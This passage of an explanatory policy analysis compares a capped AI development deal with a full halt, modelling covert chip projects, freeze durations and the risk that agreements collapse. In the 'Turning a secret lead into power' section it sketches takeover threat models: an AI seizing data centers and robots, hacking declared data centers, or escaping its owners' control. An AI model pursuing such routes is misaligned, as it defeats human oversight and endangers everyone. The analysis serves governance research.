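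### The same chips under a halt

Rodriguez and Cox write in their summary of Plan A that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the plan's open projects. The open projects keep getting more chips and better models, so a fixed stock of hidden chips soon becomes tiny by comparison. A halt loses this protection because it stops the open projects from advancing.

| Situation | Declared H100-equivalents | 100,000 hidden chips as a share | What declared chips do |
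|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, start of 2029 | 200 million | 0.05% | Train and run models, until the deal pauses training |
| Plan A, 2034 | 60 billion | 0.0002% | Train stronger models, up to a shared ceiling |
| Halt at the end of 2026, data centers kept | 50 million | 0.2% | Mostly run existing models |
| Halt with most chips destroyed | Few | Possibly most of what is left | Very little |

The third row understates the danger because the 100,000 hidden chips could be the only large cluster in the world training new models. Chips that only run old models don't advance the frontier. A covert project that started six months behind the frontier and moved at a twentieth of the old pace would pass a frozen frontier after ten years. If the frontier kept moving at even a tenth of the old pace, the project would never catch up.

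The AI Futures Project describes one way that Plan S, its version of a full halt, could fail. The scenario is set in 2040, when governments have dismantled the chip industry and talks about restarting AI development safely are making no progress. Since 2030, a covert project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. It is a few years from automating AI research, and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. The AI Futures Project says it isn't obvious whether its models would support this scenario.

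Chip failures would cancel much of the gain from better algorithms. If chips last five years on average and the project can't replace them, only about 13,500 of the 100,000 would still work in 2040. With algorithms ten times as efficient, those chips would do the work of 135,000 chips running the original algorithms, about a third more than the project started with. With algorithms 100 times as efficient, they would do the work of 1.35 million. The scenario is therefore much more plausible if the efficiency gain is close to 100-fold, or if the project can get new chips.

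A halt also leaves a covert project with less research to copy. In Hamamoto's summary of Plan S, AI research becomes taboo among computer scientists, as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower than before. The covert project would have to make most discoveries itself, with few chips for experiments, whereas under Plan A it could read about many of those discoveries.

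But Plan A would have better tools for finding the project. It expects advanced AI to help develop reliable lie detectors and ways to check what a data center is doing without exposing private data. By 2040 in its scenario, these tools provide very high confidence that no covert project exists. Plan A puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds once AI matches top human experts. A halt that stops AI well below that level would have to manage without them or wait longer for people to invent them.

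### Turning a secret lead into power

In the forum discussion of the scenario, a supporter of dismantling the chip industry argued that even a covert project that built the world's best AI would find it hard to use it to gain power in a world with few robots and no other large clusters. The usual path would be to build robots, use them to build factories, and then produce more chips and drones. Other countries would notice that much construction and could bomb it.

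On this view, Plan A is the more vulnerable arrangement because its world has billions of robots and enormous data centers by the late 2030s. A government that secretly had a superior AI might seize a few percent of those data centers, move the AI onto them and use the existing robots. Without those data centers and robots, the same AI would have to start almost from nothing.

The argument is strongest if the AI is only somewhat more capable than the best people. Its supporter concedes that it fails if a superintelligence could build decisive weapons in a basement without any industry. It is also weaker for MIRI's halt than for one that destroys the chips, because MIRI's draft would keep many declared data centers running, and an AI good enough at hacking might take some of them over. The argument also assumes that the project's owners stay in control of the AI. MIRI mainly fears that they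 wouldn't, and then the AI could be dangerous even if its owners never gained any power from it.

### The dry-tinder objection

Davidson objects to Plan A because of what would happen to the legal chips and models if somebody broke the deal. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures of dry tinder to study the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than before.

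In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also publish new methods, and regulators would ban the dangerous ones, so a defector could start using every banned method almost immediately. More and more countries and companies would be able to do this.

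Each government would then have reason to fear that a rival could get superintelligence within a week, and might decide to try to build it first. How much this adds to the danger depends on how great the danger already was. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

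The AI Futures Project proposes to address this problem by making the chips easy to destroy. New American data centers would go to Mongolia, within reach of China's military, and Chinese ones to Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep working. Forethought doubts that this threat would deter violations. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, the defector could copy its models elsewhere before losing its chips, and the country that retaliated would lose its own data centers too. By the late 2030s it might also lose most of its robots and factories.

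### How much tinder a halt leaves

The objection also applies to a full halt, but it is weaker if the halt begins early, because the models left in place would be less capable. Under Plan A, models eventually match top human experts, so a defector could immediately use millions of them for AI research. After an earlier halt, a defector would first have to build models good enough to do that research. The advantage of halting early is shrinking, since AI systems already did about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision.

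A research ban would also leave fewer unused methods for a covert project to adopt. These would be limited to what companies knew when the halt began and what people discovered illegally afterwards, since there would be no growing public collection of forbidden algorithms.

Chips are a bigger problem, because MIRI's draft lets monitored factories keep producing them. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about a hundredfold in five years. By Davidson's rule, an intelligence explosion would then be 25 times faster if the halt broke down. A halt that allowed this growth would create nearly as much potential for a rapid explosion as Plan A does by 2033. One reader of the scenario made this point about Plan S and warned that the growth could make the whole plan harmful. The reader would instead reduce the number of chips and factories and, as MIRI's draft already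 does, ban research into more efficient chips.

If the stock of chips stayed constant, a breakdown of the halt would be much less sudden. An intelligence explosion that takes a year leaves other countries months to notice and respond, but one that takes a day may be over before inspectors can report it. The threat to destroy a violator's data centers would also be more believable, because much less of the economy would depend on them.

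Davidson leans toward starting with a freeze on hardware while letting capabilities advance slowly through better software. He admits that software is more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects. Governments could reduce this risk by favoring algorithms that work only at large scale and by designing legal chips and software to work poorly without each other.

Reducing the number of legal chips would slow AI development if the agreement openly broke down, but it would also give a covert project a larger share of the chips that remain. With 50 million declared H100-equivalents, a state that openly left the agreement could quickly overtake a covert project with 100,000. If governments had destroyed all but a million of the declared chips, the covert project would have a tenth as many chips as everyone else combined, and possibly a head start of several years. Governments that want to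 dismantle most of the world's chips would therefore need to be more certain that they had found the hidden ones.

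## Estimates of how long a halt could hold

Estimates of how long a halt could last range from a few years to more than a century, partly because they measure different things. Some people estimate how much a freeze on chips would slow AI research. Others estimate when a small hidden cluster could train a dangerous model, which would make the halt unenforceable. Very few have estimated how long governments would stay in the agreement. A halt ends when either enforcement fails or governments leave, so an estimate that considers only one of these is at best an upper limit on how long the halt could last.

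Several of the figures are guesses from online forums. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centers in 2026, participants in one discussion debated how long a delay it would cause. A member of the AI Futures Project tested one guess with the AI Futures Model, the project's simulation of AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the slowdown differently in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The main figure on politics is the AI Futures Project's own, which Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

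| Question | Source | Date | What stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed | AI Futures Model | 2026 | Growth in computing power, from the start of 2027 | Automated coding in 2039 instead of 2030 |
| Research speed | AI Futures Model | 2026 | The same growth, from the start of 2029 | Automated coding in March 2031 instead of 2030 |
| Research speed | Forum participant | 2026 | Growth in computing power | A quarter of normal speed |
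| Research speed | Forum participant | 2026 | All production of processors and AI chips | Progress takes 1.3 to 3 times as long |
| Research speed | AI Futures Model, modified | 2026 | Nine-tenths of a company's research computing power, and all growth | About 6 times slower than with a freeze alone |
| Research speed | Whitfill and colleagues | November 2025 | Half of the growth in computing power | 45–50% slower |
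| Research speed | Lightcone staff member | July 2026 | Much of the chip supply, but not algorithm research | 15–30 years gained |
| Enforcement | Forum participant | 2026 | Large data centers | 10–15 years until small clusters are enough |
| Enforcement | Astral Codex Ten | July 2026 | Unmonitored use of AI chips | A few decades at most |
| Enforcement | Forum participant | 2026 | Algorithm research and progress in chips | 100 years or more |
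| Enforcement | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Large training runs and algorithm research | Potentially decades |
| Politics | AI Futures Project | 2026 | Development above Plan A's ceiling | About a 48% chance of breakdown within ten years |

The figure from Scher and colleagues is how long the restrictions might be needed, not a forecast of how long they would work.

### What happens when chip growth stops

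The AI Futures Model predicts when companies will have an automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A team member ran the model with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings and stopped the growth of computing power for both experiments and training. Companies in the simulation kept their existing chips and continued to use them for research.

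| | No freeze | Growth stops at the start of 2027 | Growth stops at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Further time to superintelligence | 1.3 years | More than 5 years | 4 years |
| Superintelligence | 2031 | 2044 or later | About 2035 |

The team member also explained the result with simpler arithmetic. From interviews and surveys, the team estimates that ten times as much computing power for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold. A hundred times as much coding labor raises it only about twofold, or perhaps threefold if the number of researchers grows as well. If K is computing power for experiments and L is labor, research effort is then roughly proportional to

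K^0.4 × L^0.24.

Computing power for experiments was growing about threefold a year and labor about twofold. The team expected those rates to slow to twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030 if nobody had built human-level AI by then. At these rates, extra chips raise research effort by 30–55% a year and extra labor raises it by 10–20%. Chips therefore account for about 70% of the growth in effort on a logarithmic scale, so stopping the growth in chips would leave the other 30%.

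The slowdown in software progress comes late because research effort keeps growing after the freeze begins, though more slowly. In the model, improvements become harder to find as software gets better, so effort has to keep growing to maintain the same pace. Without new chips, software progress gradually slows toward 30% of its normal rate. The team member estimated that it would average about half the normal rate over the first 12 years.

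The forum participant guessed that a freeze would slow AI progress to a quarter of its original speed. The guess assumes that about half of progress comes from training with more computing power, which a freeze would end. The other half comes from better algorithms, which would improve about half as fast without more chips for experiments. The full model gives a similar result. With a freeze in 2027, automated coding takes about 12 years to arrive instead of three.

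The simple version leaves out AI systems that help with research, which would reduce the slowdown by supplying labor that doesn't depend on hiring people. But labor can't replace experiments indefinitely, and in the full model, extra coding labor alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold. The team member thought these effects roughly canceled out.

Superintelligence is at least 17 years away when a freeze begins in 2027, but only about six years away when one begins in 2029. A freeze leaves existing chips in place, so companies that expand their computing power two- to threefold a year through 2027 and 2028 enter the later freeze with four to nine times as much. They are also about a year away from automated coding instead of three.

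These runs underestimate what a full halt would do, because companies in them can still train the largest models their chips allow and look for better algorithms, both of which MIRI's draft would forbid. But a freeze could push researchers to work harder on algorithms, as another participant in the discussion warned. The surveys behind the model covered marginal changes, so they may not capture how an industry would adapt to a permanent shortage.

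### Taking chips away

Reducing the number of chips slows research much more than holding it constant does. Members of the AI Futures Project modified their model to compare a company whose computing power stays constant with one that loses 90% of it and then gets no more. In the median case, the second company takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to the next, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

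The company doesn't become ten times slower because it can partly make up for missing chips with better software. If ρ is how many times research effort falls after the cut, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, the slowdown is

N = (ρ × 10^β)^(1 / (1 + β)).

If improvements never became harder to find, β would be zero and N would equal ρ. If they became harder extremely quickly, better software couldn't make up for the lost chips and N would approach 10. With the team's figure of 2.5 for ρ, N is 5 when β is 1 and 6.3 when β is 2.

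This slowdown adds to the one from a freeze. If superintelligence were six years away with a freeze, cutting computing power to a tenth might make it roughly 30 years away. This estimate is crude, partly because the comparison also freezes labor, while the run for 2029 does not. A user of the same framework found much shorter delays when modeling strikes on AI infrastructure. In the model, cutting the leading company's present and future computing power by 90% and attacking the supply chain delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years. The delay fell to six months as the strike date approached the end of the training run that would produce superintelligence.

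A Lightcone staff member's estimate of 15–30 years, from the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, is plausible if governments greatly reduce the number of chips or start early. A freeze on growth beginning a year before automated coding would probably not be enough.

### An estimate from task lengths

Whitfill and colleagues start from METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI agents complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power for research and development also grew at a roughly constant rate.

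Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ,

where E is computing power for experiments, λ is how strongly research responds to it, and β again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. When they included human researchers as well, halving the growth of computing power slowed progress by about 45%.

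The same reasoning implies that stopping growth completely would cut progress by about 90% in the long run, provided that the number of researchers kept rising. That is a bigger slowdown than the AI Futures Model gives. If the number of researchers stayed constant too, efficiency would still improve, but more and more slowly:

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β),

where g is the growth rate when the freeze begins. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year, which corresponds to a g of about 1.27. If β were 1, efficiency would improve about 14-fold in the first ten years of a freeze, compared with about 275,000-fold if it kept growing at the old rate.

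They tested the model on two families of published language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they expected. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for models that had used compute inefficiently. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

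When the model is applied to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them must come after the slowdown begins.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says the AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computation an automated coder would need. Both methods also assume that research depends heavily on computing power for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues go further and rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve software faster and faster without more chips. They say their model is accurate only until one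 begins.

### What the shorter forecasts change

The AI Futures Project has since concluded that AI is speeding up AI research much earlier than it expected. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) responded to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, the project calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

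All of the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler methods put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027.

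They did not publish a new version of the freeze calculation. But an agreement signed today could hardly take effect before 2027, which under the new forecasts is a year or less before AI can replace the best human researchers. The situation now resembles the older run that began in 2029 much more than the one that began in 2027. If the same slowdown applied, superintelligence would arrive about six years after a freeze on chip growth, rather than 17 or more.

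Even the six-year estimate may be too long. A superhuman researcher is a later milestone than an automated coder, so AI development would be further along at the start of a 2027 freeze than it was in the older run. AI labor may also raise research effort more than it does in the model, and a shortage of new chips would then slow research less. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's mistake and reached no strong conclusions. If chips matter more than they thought, however, a freeze would slow research more.

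Their forecasts have also changed quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's forecasts became slightly shorter in August and much shorter in November. A forecast that can move by a year within a few months is a weak basis for choosing when a halt must begin. But in every version, the same freeze achieves less if it starts after AI has begun doing much of the research.

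### When small clusters become enough

The time until enforcement fails depends on how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100 times as much computation as a hidden cluster can provide. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the run will fit on the cluster after about 4.2 years. At a quarter of that rate on a logarithmic scale, the requirement falls by a factor of 3^(1/4), or about 1.32, each year, and the run will fit after about 17 years.

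| Pace of algorithmic progress | If the normal rate is threefold a year | If the normal rate is tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| Half | 8.4 years | 4 years |
| A quarter | 17 years | 8 years |
| A tenth | 42 years | 20 years |

A freeze on chips alone would stretch 4.2 years to about 8.4, because it would slow algorithmic progress only by about half, on average, over the first 12 years. The one-quarter figure from the AI Futures Model run doesn't apply here because it includes the loss of growth in training compute, which doesn't affect how much computation a capability requires. Reaching 17 years would take research restrictions as well.

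People disagree about how much restrictions would slow research. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold by judging which methods were safe. They imagined an Indian company publishing a new training dataset that makes models subtly smarter. An American agency with 200 employees receives complaints about the dataset, but also about bias and an ocean data center harming fish. Companies elsewhere copy the method before the agency reacts. This is a realistic problem for Plan A, which leaves most research legal. MIRI's ban would leave regulators fewer close cases to judge.

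The estimate of 10–15 years is the time until someone could train a model better than today's best on a cluster too small to count as a data center. It assumes that algorithms keep improving at their current speed, with some allowance for a sudden breakthrough. The estimate may be too long, because hardware worth about $1 million can do 10^24 operations in a year at the speed MIRI assumes, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that gap would close in about four years.

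The participant who would stop research on both algorithms and faster chips thought governments could then go 100 years or more before having to choose between faster computers and total surveillance. This estimate assumed that the stigma around AI research and the laws against it would both last, though the participant expected that in most cases they would eventually break down. The participant also accepted that a sudden breakthrough in training efficiency was possible and might justify giving up substantial civil liberties.

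On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes a position between these two. He thinks governments could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities with little sacrifice, but that stopping it might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth in general, so he wants a plan that finishes within a few decades. He also argues that even if governments could enforce a halt for longer, the added delay would leave more time for nuclear war, engineered pandemics or other disasters that advanced AI might help prevent. He thinks this alone suggests a delay of decades rather than centuries.

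### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how much each assumption changes the result when the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much algorithm research continues | All of it: 4.2 years for a hundredfold fall | A tenth: 42 years | 10 times |
| Whether governments freeze chips or remove nine-tenths of them | Freeze | Removal | About 6 times |
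| When the freeze starts | A year before automated coding: 6 years to superintelligence | Three years before: at least 17 | Nearly 3 times |
| How fast algorithms normally improve | Tenfold a year: 2 years for a hundredfold fall | Threefold: 4.2 years | About 2 times |

The pace of algorithm research explains nearly all of the difference between the estimates of 10–15 years and 100 or more, because both participants were discussing the same small clusters. It is also the hardest factor to verify. If research continues at full speed, algorithms improve threefold each year, which makes each hidden chip 59,000 times as useful for training after ten years. At a tenth of that pace, the gain over ten years is only threefold.

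The table leaves out sudden breakthroughs because nobody has a good estimate of how likely they are. The different kind of AI that Steven Byrnes expects would invalidate the longest estimates, regardless of what happened to chips. Someone who thinks today's methods are the only practical route to superintelligence has much better reason to think a long halt could hold.

The estimates also define failure differently. The AI Futures Model run measures the time until companies working legally automate coding or reach superintelligence. The estimates for small clusters measure the time until somebody could train a powerful model in secret. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade for a covert project includes the time the project needs for its own research.

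### When the agreement itself breaks down

An enforceable agreement can still collapse because governments no longer want it. Alexander considers this the biggest risk of moving slowly. The START and New START treaties worked well enough technically, and they limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. But Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

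According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that its proposed agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The scenario's authors individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening at all. If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, 48% over a decade would mean about 6.3% a year. The agreement would then have a 27% chance of lasting 20 years and a 14% chance of lasting 30.

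Friedman thinks the project underestimates the political problem. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give a country a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Washington might reject the agreement because it would let Chinese companies catch up, and Beijing could see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. A president would also need cooperation from Congress, the courts and private companies, and later presidents would have to maintain the policy. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership.

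The 48% figure is for Plan A, and the risk for a full halt could be higher or lower. Countries that stay in Plan A get new AI systems and rapid economic growth, while a halt gives them mainly safety, which may seem less valuable after years without a disaster. But by Davidson's dry-tinder argument, a country's immediate gain from leaving a halt would be much smaller than from leaving Plan A.

One supporter of dismantling the chip industry expects politics to help a long halt. The supporter argues that if the world made as much progress toward democracy and peace over the next century as Europe has made since 1926, with France and Germany now friendly, the great powers might be able to restart AI development safely. This argument depends on the halt lasting until relations improve, and relations can also get worse, as with New START.

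Political risk makes the longest technical estimates less important than they look. If h is the rate at which agreements break down and enforcement becomes impossible after T years, the average life of a halt is

(1 − e^(−h × T)) / h.

A 48% risk over ten years corresponds to an h of about 0.065. The table shows the average life of a halt at this risk and at half of it.

| Enforcement becomes impossible after | Average life at the estimated risk | Average life at half the risk |
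|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 9.6 years | 12 years |
| 30 years | 13 years | 19 years |
| 100 years | 15 years | 29 years |

At the estimated political risk, extending the technical limit from 30 years to 100 adds only about two years to the halt's average duration. Halving that risk adds about six years if the technical limit is 30. These averages treat serious impairment as the end of the halt, although governments might repair a weakened agreement. They also count only the time until the breakdown. If governments had dismantled the chip industry, they might have another 10 to 20 years to negotiate a new agreement while companies rebuilt the industry.
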